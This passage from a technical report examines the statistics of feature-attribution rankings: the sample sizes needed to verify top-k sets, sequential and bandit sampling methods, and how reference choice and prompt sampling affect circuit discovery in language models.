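Rank-biased overlap can take many more values, so small changes do not automatically exceed its threshold. On Give Me Some Credit with random rows, 23% to 42% of pairs exceeded the threshold for the decision tree and both neural networks.

These bands provide a scale for disagreement, but Hwang and colleagues state that they are neither confidence intervals nor tests with a chosen false-positive rate. The band's width reflects the range of settings the researchers tried, not sampling error. They picked settings that roughly matched the variation in their data, with a $q$ of about 0.4 for rankings and similar choices for the Dirichlet model. Because the reference was fitted to the observed noise, it cannot independently test whether that noise is large.

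The study also offers a score more like a p-value, the probability that five rankings from the Mallows model would disagree at least as much as an applicant's five explanations did. The rejected applicant with no stable top features scored 0.002, and the median applicant in German Credit scored 0.68. The low score is a useful warning that the rejected applicant's explanation is unusually unstable. However, the score depends on $q$, and a small value does not indicate a baseline effect, because all five explanations had the same intended reference.

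An analyst could use the five random and five K-means runs to test whether compressing the background changes the ranking. Testing each of the 9,000 applicants in Give Me Some Credit separately would be impractical, because Holm's first threshold would be 0.0000056. Reaching it would take 11 runs per background, or about 22 days on the same graphics processor. Five runs per background are enough for a single test that averages each run pair's distance over all applicants before shuffling. However, K-means runs vary much less than random ones, so a small p-value could result from that difference alone, and the analyst would still have to compare the average gaps.

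## How many samples a top-k claim needs

If each score is based on too few draws, a real change in the top-k set can be impossible to confirm with any test. The number of draws needed depends on the gap in score between the features at the edge of the set and on how much individual draws vary.

### Separating two features

Suppose the estimator averages $n$ independent draws for each of two features, and single draws have standard deviations $s_i$ and $s_j$. The estimated gap then has a variance of $(s_i^2+s_j^2)/n$. A two-sided test at the 5% level separates the features if the estimated gap is more than $z=1.96$ standard errors from zero. Setting the true gap $g$ equal to that threshold and solving for $n$ gives

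$$n=\Big(\frac{z}{g}\Big)^2(s_i^2+s_j^2).$$

For a gap of 0.02 and standard deviations of 0.10, this is $(1.96/0.02)^2\times0.02=192.1$, or 193 draws per feature. But with 193 draws the estimated gap passes the threshold only half the time. Raising this probability, called the test's power, to 80% means replacing 1.96 with $1.96+0.84=2.80$, where 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. This requires 393 draws per feature.

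| Gap | Draws per feature, 50% power | Draws per feature, 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 49 | 99 |
| 0.02 | 193 | 393 |
| 0.01 | 769 | 1,570 |
| 0.005 | 3,074 | 6,280 |

Halving the gap quadruples both numbers.

The true gap is unknown in advance, and using an estimate from a short pilot run is risky. With 100 pilot draws per feature, the estimated gap in this example has a standard error of 0.014. An estimate one standard error too high would give a sample size of 66 draws instead of 193, and one that is too low by the same amount would give about 2,240. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest gap that would matter and calculate the sample size from that.

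Goldwasser and Hooker use this formula in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* for features with separate draws. They also offer a version that gives each feature draws in proportion to its variance, which needs the same total number of draws, and they leave the best split as an open problem. For a single pair, the standard answer in survey statistics is to split the draws in proportion to the standard deviations. With standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.30 and a gap of 0.02, this split takes about 1,540 draws, while either published version takes about 1,920.

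If both features use the same random orders, the variance of the difference, $s_i^2+s_j^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$, replaces the sum of variances. A correlation of 0.5 between the two features' draws lowers the required number of samples from 193 to 97, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 289.

All these figures assume that the average of many draws is roughly normal. Guarantees without that assumption need far more draws. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to rank and prune pieces of context, bounds the sampling error of all $d$ scores at once by $B\sqrt{2\ln(2d/\delta)/M}$, where $B$ is the largest possible output, $M$ the number of random orders and $\delta$ the permitted failure rate. The top-k set is correct if every error is below half the boundary gap. With 20 features, outputs between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.02 and $\delta=0.05$, guaranteeing this takes about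 134,000 orders. The number is so high because the bound uses the full range of the output instead of the much smaller spread of actual draws, which the formula above uses.

The same work adds a second term of $2\epsilon$ for a learned value function whose outputs are off by up to $\epsilon$. Sampling more orders does not shrink that term, so if the boundary gap is below $4\epsilon$, the bound cannot guarantee the top-k set with any number of samples.

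### Showing that two features changed places

As with the bootstrap intervals, the analyst tests the gap under each baseline and claims a reversal only if the tests show clear gaps in opposite directions.

If a claimed reversal must pass both tests at the 5% level, its error rate is at most 5%, not 10%. When the reversal is not real, at least one of its two parts is false. The test of that part passes by mistake at most 5% of the time, so both tests pass together at most 5% of the time. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) states the general rule, which it credits to Berger (1982): when a claim needs every part to be true, the largest of the parts' p-values is a valid p-value for the whole claim. The runs do not have to be independent, so the rule also covers shared draws.

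If the analyst named the pair and the direction of the change in advance, one-sided tests at 5% are enough, and the number of draws needed falls from 393 to 310. The error rate reaches 5% only when one gap is zero and the other is very large. If both gaps are zero and the runs are independent, both tests succeed in 0.25% of studies.

Confirming a reversal requires both tests to succeed, which lowers power. If two independent tests each have 80% power, together they confirm a real reversal 64% of the time. If the gap is 0.02 under one baseline and −0.02 under the other, detecting the reversal with 80% power takes 516 draws per feature under each baseline, using two-sided tests.

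When the gaps differ in size, the smaller one accounts for most of the draws needed. For gaps of 0.02 and −0.05, about 400 draws per feature under the first baseline and 150 under the second give 80% power to show the reversal. Showing only that the gap changed, by 0.07, would take 65 draws per feature under each baseline. Sharing draws between baselines can reduce that 65 further, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to show the reversal, because each gap must be distinguished from zero separately.

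### Ties and tolerances

As the gap approaches zero, the required number of draws grows without limit. Exact ties also occur. In the earlier function $x_1+3x_2x_3$, the second and third features have the same score, so no number of draws can establish an order between them.

The usual solution is to choose a tolerance $\epsilon$, a difference too small to matter, and accept any set in which no feature scores more than $\epsilon$ below the true $k$-th score. The smallest gap the analyst must resolve is then about $\epsilon$ rather than zero, so the number of samples needed is bounded.

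However, a tolerance can make the baseline appear to change the top-k set when it has no effect. If two features tie for third place under both baselines, a correct algorithm may return one of them for the first baseline and the other for the second. Both answers are within the tolerance, but the top-3 sets differ. A claim that the baseline changed the set therefore requires gaps that are distinguishable from zero under each baseline, even if the search for the sets used a tolerance.

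### Verifying the ranks that came out on top

Analysts often choose which features to compare after seeing the ranking, which raises the error rate. If two features tie, each leads half the time, and a one-sided 5% test of whichever one leads gives a false result in 10% of runs. Testing at 2.5% instead brings the rate back to 5%, and is the same as an ordinary two-sided 5% test. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) notes that Gutmann and Maymin showed in 1987 that comparing the winner with the runner-up in this way is enough to confirm the winner among any number of candidates.

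Their result requires equal variances. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker give an example with five candidates in which the truly best one has a very noisy estimate. That candidate often ranks third or lower, so a test that compares only the winner and the runner-up excludes it, and the test then confirms a false winner at least 34.4% of the time.

Their own test compares the winner with every other feature. Let $x_1$ be the winner's score, $x_j$ a rival's, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard errors. The p-value for this pair is

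$$p_{1j}=\frac{1-\Phi\big((x_1-\bar\mu)/\bar\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((\eta-\bar\mu)/\bar\sigma\big)},\qquad \bar\mu=\frac{\sigma_j^2x_1+\sigma_1^2x_j}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2},\qquad \bar\sigma=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\eta$ is the larger of $\bar\mu$ and the best score among the remaining features. If the two features were truly tied, the winner's score would follow a normal curve centred on their weighted average $\bar\mu$. Because feature 1 did win, only the part of the curve above $\eta$ is possible, and $p_{1j}$ is the share of that part lying above $x_1$. The numerator is the ordinary one-sided p-value for the gap. The denominator is often one half, which doubles it.

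Suppose three features have scores of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42, with standard errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05. Comparing the first feature with the second gives a p-value of 0.005. Comparing it with the third gives 0.12, because the third score is much less certain. The test for first place uses the largest p-value, so the first feature's rank is unverified.

Goldwasser and Hooker apply this test to attribution scores in two ways. To verify an ordered ranking, they test first place against all ranks below it, then second place against all ranks below it, and so on until a test fails. To verify a top-k set, they test each feature inside it against each feature outside, and all of these tests must succeed. Neither procedure divides the 5% among its comparisons. The set is usually easier to verify than the ranking because the order inside it does not matter.

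Both procedures assume that the scores are unbiased, normal and independent, with known variances. Chen, Tang and Allen object in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) that normality and independence rarely hold in practice. Normality is a reasonable approximation for scores that average thousands of draws. Independence is harder to justify, because KernelSHAP estimates all its scores from the same coalitions and many tools reuse the same background rows for every feature.

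Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, gives a rule that doesn't assume independence. The rule divides the gap between each feature inside the top k and each feature outside it by the standard error of that gap, including any covariance. If the smallest of these ratios exceeds 1.96, the top-k set is verified at the 5% level. When the gaps have strong negative correlations, the rule can miss sets that Sood's full test would verify. In one constructed case, the rule succeeded in under 6% of trials, while the full test succeeded in all of them.

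By this rule, the evidence in the earlier hospital-admission example supports a change in the top two features, from age and glucose under the average-adult baseline to glucose and weight under the over-60 baseline. Every gap in that example had a standard error of 0.028. Under the average-adult baseline, second-place glucose led third-place blood pressure by 0.11, or 3.9 standard errors. Under the over-60 baseline, second-place weight led third-place blood pressure by 0.07, or 2.5 standard errors. Both gaps pass. The simultaneous rank intervals could not show this change because they corrected for every comparison, including those between features within the top two.

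When the analyst picks the sets after seeing them, the argument for using 5% under each baseline holds only if the runs are independent. If the runs share draws, 2.5% under each baseline is safe, and both sets in the example still pass at that level.

Sood's method also gives a lower confidence bound for the boundary gap. When all the standard errors are equal, this bound is the least-separated gap minus 1.96 standard errors. The bounds here are about 0.055 for the average-adult baseline and 0.015 for the over-60 baseline, so the margin is much less certain for the over-60 set.

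### How often real rankings pass

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their procedures on neural networks for five datasets with 12 to 30 features. They explained 30 inputs per dataset 50 times each, with both permutation-style Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP. Both methods used the default budget of $2d+2048$ coalitions, with ten background draws for each coalition. For every input, they recorded how often a verified ranking or top-5 set was wrong, treating the most common result as correct.

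Across all settings, the highest error rate for any input was 4% when the permitted rate was 5%, 8% when it was 10%, and 12% when it was 20%. The method therefore stayed within the permitted rate in these tests. However, runs that verified nothing counted as error-free, so the low rates partly reflect how often the method made no claim.

On German Credit, with about 2,090 coalitions per explanation, the procedure failed to verify even the first rank at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs. The median input had one verified rank, or two when the permitted error was 20%. A top-ranked feature may be correct even if its rank is unverified, but a lender who reported the top four features from a default run would usually be claiming more than the run could establish.

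### Sampling until the result is significant

Sampling until the test succeeds, known as optional stopping, inflates the error rate because every look at the data is another chance for a false result. If two features tie and the analyst tests them at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the test separates them at some point in 19% of studies. This rises to 37% with 100 batches, and a false separation is certain with no limit on the number of batches.

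Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms for choosing the number of samples. SPRT-SHAP, based on Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test, adds samples to a KernelSHAP estimate in batches of 1,000. After each batch, it computes how many times more likely the data are under the estimated gap between two features' attributions than under a gap of zero. It accepts the ranking when this ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ for every relevant pair of features. With a permitted error $\alpha$ of 10% and $\beta=0.2$, the threshold is 8. If the algorithm has not accepted the ranking after 50,000 samples, it stops.

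StableSHAP scores each feature with a separate set of draws, starting with 100. When a pair fails the test, it uses the sample-size formula to estimate how many draws the pair needs, discards the old draws for those two features, and tests again with new draws. It allows up to 10,000 draws per feature. On one input from the Adult census data, it used only the initial 100 draws for marital status, the clear leader, and used most of the rest on features near the edge of the top five and one noisy feature further down.

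| Algorithm and target | Worst error, 10% permitted | Worst error, 20% permitted | Datasets where it failed to finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StableSHAP, top 2 in order | 8% | 16% | none |
| StableSHAP, top 5 in order | 10% | 20% | none |
| StableSHAP, top-5 set | 10% | 20% | none |
| SPRT-SHAP, top 2 in order | 0% | 4% | one of five |
| SPRT-SHAP, top 5 in order | no result | 0% | five at 10%, four at 20% |
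| SPRT-SHAP, top-5 set | 0% | 8% | none |

These rates are less reassuring than they look, because the experiments kept only inputs on which the algorithm finished in at least 90% of runs. That leaves out near-ties, where false results are most likely and both algorithms have a weakness.

Wald's guarantee holds when the analyst fixes the alternative in advance, but SPRT-SHAP refits it to the latest estimate at every check. In the simplest case, its threshold at the 10% level amounts to one feature leading the other by about 2.35 standard errors, however many checks came before. This is stricter than a single test, but over 50 checks, a pair of tied features would still cross it in more than 10% of studies. StableSHAP's new draws make each test valid on its own, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of a false pass. A tied pair tested three times at the 10% level passes at least once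 27% of the time.

A plan with a fixed number of looks avoids both problems. Goldwasser and Hooker mention such designs, which come from clinical trials, as a possible improvement. Pocock's version, with five equally spaced looks, keeps the overall error at 5% by raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors.

### Top-k identification as a bandit problem

StableSHAP saves samples by ignoring features whose rank is already clear. Computer scientists study the same idea as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants to find the $k$ best in as few plays as possible. In attribution, each feature is a machine, and each play is one random draw of the feature's contribution.

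*SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for lenders who must tell rejected applicants which factors counted most against them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every returned feature should score no more than $\epsilon$ below the true $k$-th highest score. The simplest way to meet this guarantee is to sample until every feature's confidence interval is narrower than $\epsilon$, but this wastes samples on features that are clearly inside or outside the top $k$.

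SHAP@k instead compares two features: the one inside the current top k with the lowest lower limit and the one outside with the highest upper limit. It stops when their intervals overlap by at most $\epsilon$. If the intervals are $0.30\pm0.02$ and $0.27\pm0.02$, they overlap by 0.01, so with $\epsilon=0.005$ sampling continues. Once both narrow to $\pm0.0175$, the overlap is 0.005 and sampling stops. Until then, one version, SamplingSHAP@k, draws new samples only for these two features, picking the pair again each time. KernelSHAP estimates all scores together, so KernelSHAP@k uses the stopping rule but can't limit sampling to the pair.

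Kariyappa and colleagues looked for the top four features behind rejections, with an approved applicant as the baseline, $\epsilon=0.005$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$. On German Credit, coded as 61 features, SamplingSHAP@k needed 27,982 model evaluations on average, compared with 397,607 when every interval had to be narrow. KernelSHAP@k needed 27,632 instead of 221,114. The savings were smaller on Give Me Some Credit, which has only 11 features. There, SamplingSHAP@k needed 3,184 evaluations instead of 10,501, and KernelSHAP@k needed 5,593 instead of 6,883.

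The guarantee has the same gap as before, because SHAP@k checks its rule after every new pair of draws but never widens its intervals to allow for the repeated checks. With $\delta=10^{-6}$ and 61 features, the intervals extend more than five standard errors in each direction, which in practice leaves an ample margin for those checks. With $\delta=0.05$, the margin would be much smaller.

The choice of draws can also make features easier to compare. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* that the accuracy of a top-k set depends on the covariance between scores as well as their variances, which alone determine the accuracy of individual scores. If two scores err in the same direction, the gap between them barely changes.

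Their method, comparable marginal contributions sampling (CMCS), scores all features against the same random coalition. It picks a size from 0 to $d$ with equal probability, then a random coalition $S$ of that size, and records

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\setminus\{i\})$$

for every feature $i$. Each round takes $d+1$ evaluations, since $v(S)$ serves for all the features, and the averages converge to the Shapley values.

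The function $x_1x_2x_3$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, shows the effect. In permutation sampling, the feature that comes last gets all the credit and the others get none, so the gap between two features has a variance of 2/3 per order. In CMCS, all three features get credit when $S$ contains all of them, and the variance of the gap is 1/6 per round. A CMCS round takes up to four evaluations, while a permutation takes only two new ones, but CMCS still has half the variance of permutation sampling for equal computing time.

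Kolpaczki and colleagues conjecture that the covariance is usually positive but do not prove it for all functions. Their experiments fit the conjecture, since CMCS had slightly larger errors in the scores than permutation sampling but found the top features more accurately. KernelSHAP often did about as well as the improved versions of CMCS on a fixed budget, so covariance is not the only way to get a good top-k set.

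The next table gives the average number of evaluations of $v$ needed to find the top five features with $\epsilon=0.0005$ and $\delta=0.01$. CMCS@k combines shared coalitions with SHAP@k's choice of two features.

| Scores to rank | Features | SamplingSHAP@k | CMCS, all features equally | CMCS@k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, effect on model accuracy | 14 | 38,998 | 137,861 | 30,995 |
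| German Credit, effect on model accuracy | 20 | 21,939 | 56,738 | 16,437 |
| Adult, single predictions | 14 | 18,464 | 55,779 | 14,406 |

CMCS@k saved 21% of evaluations when explaining accuracy on Adult and 25% on German Credit. For single predictions on Adult it saved 22%, but the standard errors of the two averages were about as large as the difference between them. Concentrating samples on the top-k boundary mattered more than covariance, since CMCS without that concentration needed three to four times as many evaluations. The German Credit result is not comparable with those of Kariyappa and colleagues, who explained individual rejections rather than accuracy.

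The number of evaluations needed varied far more between tasks than between methods. CMCS@k needed about 3,000 evaluations to rank the features of a diabetes dataset by their effect on accuracy, but 568,000 for the predictions of a language model that rates film reviews. Kolpaczki and colleagues attributed the highest counts to large differences in difficulty between individual inputs. Both SHAP@k and CMCS rank signed scores, so an analyst who ranks by absolute value would have to adapt them.

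*Top-k on a Budget* (2026) uses low-compute estimates to rule out items far from the top-k boundary. The number of high-compute evaluations it needs then depends on how many near-ties remain at the boundary. RAMPART, the algorithm that Chen, Tang and Allen propose for global rankings, also eliminates candidates, dropping the weaker half of the features in each round. It assumes no ties among the top k.

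### Dividing the budget

A baseline study must choose how many coalitions or feature orders, background rows and seeds to use, and, if it uses a path method, how many integration steps. The following procedure sets these numbers, starting with the one where a mistake would do the most harm.

1. **Choose the claim and run a pilot.** Fix $k$, the smallest gap that matters and the power. Then run the estimator about ten times under each baseline, first with the same background rows and then with new ones, to find which features lie near the boundary and how much of the variance comes from the rows. Leave the pilot draws out of the final test, because they helped to choose the pair.

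2. **Set the path steps.** Double the steps, as described earlier, until the boundary gap moves by less than about a tenth of the smallest gap that matters. Subtract the error that remains from the gap before calculating the sample size. A remaining error of 0.002 turns a gap of 0.02 into 0.018 and raises the 393 draws to 485. Shapley methods skip this step.

3. **Balance rows against coalitions.** With $M$ coalitions or orders on the same $B$ background rows, the variance of the gap has the two parts described earlier, roughly $a/B+c/M$, where $a$ and $c$ are the row and coalition variances from the pilot. For a fixed number of combinations $MB$, this is smallest when the two terms are equal.

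4. **Split the draws into seeds.** Ten runs of 150 orders give the same average precision as one run of 1,500, and they also show how much the runs differ. With very few runs that spread is itself uncertain, and the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.26 with ten runs and 2.78 with five. Ten to twenty runs are a reasonable compromise, provided that each contains enough coalitions for a stable regression.

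5. **Give the closer contest more draws.** Calculate the sample size separately for each baseline, using its own gap and variance, and add some extra to the easier one so that it does not lower the power of the joint test.

6. **Test once, or at looks planned in advance.** If the boundary gap is still unclear when the budget runs out, report the features as unresolved at that budget, with an interval for the gap.

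The third step can take most of the computation. Suppose that $a$ and $c$ are both 0.02, and the analyst wants 80% power to detect a gap of 0.02. The best balance between orders and rows is 785 of each, or about 616,000 combinations. Halving the gap multiplies the number of combinations by 16, because the rows and the orders both have to quadruple.

Drawing a new row for each order, as described earlier, avoids most of that computation. If the effect of an order also depends on the row, the variance per order could exceed $a + c$. Even at twice that sum, 0.08, 1,570 orders with one row each would be enough, and halving the gap would only quadruple that number. If the lender's reference is a published file of 100 applicants, the same method works by drawing each row from the file.

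## Changing the reference in language-model circuit discovery

Attribution methods can score a model's internal parts as well as its inputs. Circuit discovery scores the connections inside a language model to find a small set that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The connections take the place of features, and the baseline, usually called the reference, is the set of values that replace the connections' normal signals. Changing the reference can change which connections rank highest, but so can changing the example prompts.

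### How an edge gets its score

A transformer language model consists mainly of attention heads and MLPs, which process each word's representation separately. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat each head and MLP as a node, and each route from one node's output to a later node's input as an edge. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model often used in this work, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of edges that preserves the model's behaviour on a task when all the other edges carry replacement values.

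Most tasks consist of pairs of prompts. For subject–verb agreement, the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet". The metric is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. Activation patching runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and records the change in the metric. An edge that carries the same signal for both prompts scores zero, as a black pixel does against a black baseline.

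Such an edge can get a nonzero score with other references. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average over many prompts, mean-positional ablation uses a separate average for each position in the prompt, and zero ablation uses zeros. An edge that carries the meaning of "cabinet" has no effect under patching here, but it might under zero ablation. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that zeros can fall outside a model's normal range and break the model even when the edge is unimportant. They expect mean ablation and patching to give similar results.

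Patching every edge separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\nabla_vL(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean prompt $s$ and the corrupted prompt $s'$, and $\nabla_vL$ is the slope of the loss (the metric with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of $v$.

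This estimate fails where the slope at the clean prompt is flat. Suppose the metric equals the edge's signal up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric by 1, but EAP gives a score of 0. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over $m$ blends of the two prompts:

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_vL\Big(s'+\tfrac km(s-s')\Big).$$

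The method blends the numerical vectors that represent the words. If the signal rises evenly from 0 to 2, the five steps that Hanna and colleagues recommend give slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The resulting score is 0.8, so some integration error remains.

Using more integration steps does not always make EAP-IG scores converge to the patching effect. Suppose an input $x$ rises from 0 to 1, edge A carries $x^2$, edge B carries $x$, and the metric is $A^2+0.8B$. Patching A lowers the metric by 1, and patching B lowers it by 0.8. EAP-IG multiplies each edge's total change by the metric's average slope with respect to that edge. Even with very fine steps, this gives about 0.67 for A and 0.8 for B, so B wrongly ranks first. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proves that integrated gradients can misorder edges in this way. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies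 the slope at each step by the edge's change in that step, which gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.8 here.

In the last stage, EAP-IG ranks the edges by absolute score, adds them with a greedy search, and removes any that have lost their connection to the input or output. The selected edges resemble a top-k set, but their number can change with the scores.

### The Méloux study

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG circuits vary, in a study later presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. There were three tasks:

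- Subject–verb agreement used short phrases that differ only in number.
- Indirect object identification (IOI) used sentences such as "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Sara".
- Greater-Than used sentences such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11", where the model should choose an end year after 1142. The corrupted prompt changes the start year's last two digits to 01.

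The researchers first compared individual prompts and found that exact patching scores for the same edge varied widely, and that EAP scores varied even more relative to their means. The conference version of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* concludes that an edge's causal effect is a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property. In this report's terms, each prompt has its own target value. The average over a task's prompts is still fixed, but a small sample of prompts gives a poor estimate of it.

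The researchers then drew 100 bootstrap datasets, resampling whole prompt pairs, and found a circuit for each. They also generated new datasets from the same templates and, for two tasks, paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits. The last column, calculated from the appendix, covers only the five model and task combinations with results for all three schemes.

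| Source of variation | Published mean | Same five combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues read the low bootstrap figure as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample. They are probably right, but sampling alone should not make bootstrap datasets much more variable than new datasets of the same size. The prompts seem to differ too. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's on 66% of bootstrap prompts but on only 15% of newly generated ones. So the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 can't be attributed to the resampling method.

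### Changing only the reference

Méloux and colleagues also varied the method's settings on a fixed dataset. Some rows of their results change the scoring method or the way of combining prompts, but several use EAP-IG, sum the scores over prompts, and differ only in the reference. The table below compares two of these, mean ablation and patching.

The published overlaps are with a "median" circuit for each task. When the median circuit is identical to one of the two circuits we are comparing, its overlap with the other is the overlap between the two. The last column gives the bootstrap overlap for the same model and task.

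| Model and task | Edges, mean / patching | Overlap, mean with patching | Bootstrap overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 28 / 16 | 0.571 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 24 / 25 | 0.960 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 5 / 7 | 0.714 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 26 / 26 | 1.000 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 / 20 | 1.000 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1 / 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

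Except for the one-edge circuit, changing the reference altered the circuit less than resampling the prompts did. The overlap of 0.571 on Greater-Than equals 16/28, so all 16 edges of the patching circuit are in the mean-ablation circuit. In every other row, the smaller circuit is also contained in the larger, or the two are identical. Where the circuits differ, one has more edges than the other, so a comparison at equal size might find less disagreement, or none.

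Given these figures, if one team used mean ablation and another used patching, each with its own prompts, an overlap of 0.57 on Greater-Than would not be evidence that the reference mattered, because two teams with the same reference could easily agree less.

These results do not show that the reference has no effect. The two references used the same prompts, while the bootstrap circuits used different ones, so the comparison has the same bias as judging a shared-seed difference against a different-seed noise floor. EAP-IG has no random draws once the prompts are fixed, so the 12 extra edges on Greater-Than come from the change of reference. With only one dataset, we cannot tell whether the same edges would appear with other prompts.

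The result also depends on which references are compared. For the instruction-tuned Llama on IOI, the patching circuit had seven edges and the mean-positional circuit had six. They shared two edges, an overlap of 0.182, which is below the bootstrap figure of 0.34.

Some of these circuits explain little of the model's behaviour. The agreement circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama had an overlap of 0.960, but their predictions differed from the full model's on about three quarters of prompts.

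### Noise as a reference, and the 0.8 bar

In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues replaced the corrupted prompt with the clean prompt plus noise at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. More noise generally produced less faithful circuits that agreed less with one another, but above 0.5 the circuits became more stable again and performed poorly. The relative variation peaked at about 0.2, where the error was still fairly low, and the researchers suggest starting stress tests at that amplitude.

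Each amplitude sets how far the replacement signal is from the clean one, so each is a different reference. The sweep therefore changes the target along with the noise and cannot separate their effects. The results above 0.5 show that a method can return the same poor circuit every time.

Méloux and colleagues also tentatively propose a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the threshold for calling a circuit stable. It is best read as a convention. In the bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on the agreement task meets the threshold, with a circuit of one edge.

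The bar is much stricter for small circuits. Two circuits of five edges must be identical to pass, because one differing edge in each gives an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. Two circuits of 20 edges can differ in two edges each, and two circuits of 1,000 can differ in 111 each. Circuits made of nodes also pass more easily than circuits made of edges, because two circuits can connect the same nodes through different edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports node-level overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds for all twelve combinations of model and task tested.

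Showing that two references agree requires comparing the overlap between them with the overlap within each, even if the threshold is met under both.

### When prompts use different circuits

A model may handle two versions of a task differently, so not all variation between prompts is error. Suppose half of a task's prompts are active sentences and half are passive. Edge A scores 1 on active sentences and 0 on passive ones, while edge B scores 0.45 on both. Over the whole task, A leads by 0.50 to 0.45. In a random sample of 100 prompts, B leads if fewer than 45 are active, which happens 14% of the time. Every score is exact, so these reversals come only from the mix of sentences. Using 50 prompts of each type would eliminate the reversals, but the overall ranking would still be wrong for passive sentences.

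Wu and colleagues found a strong case of this in GPT-2 small. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts, and the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase the task in countless ways.

However, a model may be doing the same thing even when the circuits extracted from it have different edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, using groups of words that differed in frequency. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

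A transfer test can help tell these cases apart. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) took a circuit found on one version of a task and measured how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on another. They counted a failure only if the loss exceeded a noise floor estimated by bootstrapping the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither. Edge overlap predicted the outcome poorly, since its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way.

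The one-way transfers are harder to interpret than the failures in both directions, because one circuit may contain the other. Even so, the results make it unsafe to treat all variation between prompts as noise.

### A crossed experiment

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) comes closest to a full crossed design. It combined seven analytic choices for GPT-2 small on IOI, including the replacement method, the corrupted prompts, the metric and the seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The mean Jaccard index between these circuits was only 0.14, but they ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit cannot have an index above 0.001.

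Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the replacement method lowered this to 70.1%, fixing the metric to 59.4%, and fixing the seed, which selected the prompts, only to 73.1%. Prompt sampling therefore mattered far less than in the Méloux study, likely in part because swapping a few edges rarely changes such a broad statement. Mahale's variance decomposition does find a large role for the reference, since the interaction between replacement method and corrupted prompts accounts for 78.8% of the variance in circuit size, but it does not analyse which edges are in the circuit.

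Separating the reference from the other sources would take an experiment with a fixed circuit size and four kinds of comparison.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the difference contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt sample | Template, reference, scoring method | Sampling error, which gives the noise floor |
| EAP-IG to exact patching | Prompts, reference | Error of the approximation |
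| Template | Reference, scoring method | Real differences between templates, plus sampling error |
| Reference | Prompts, scoring method | Effect of the reference, plus any change in approximation error |

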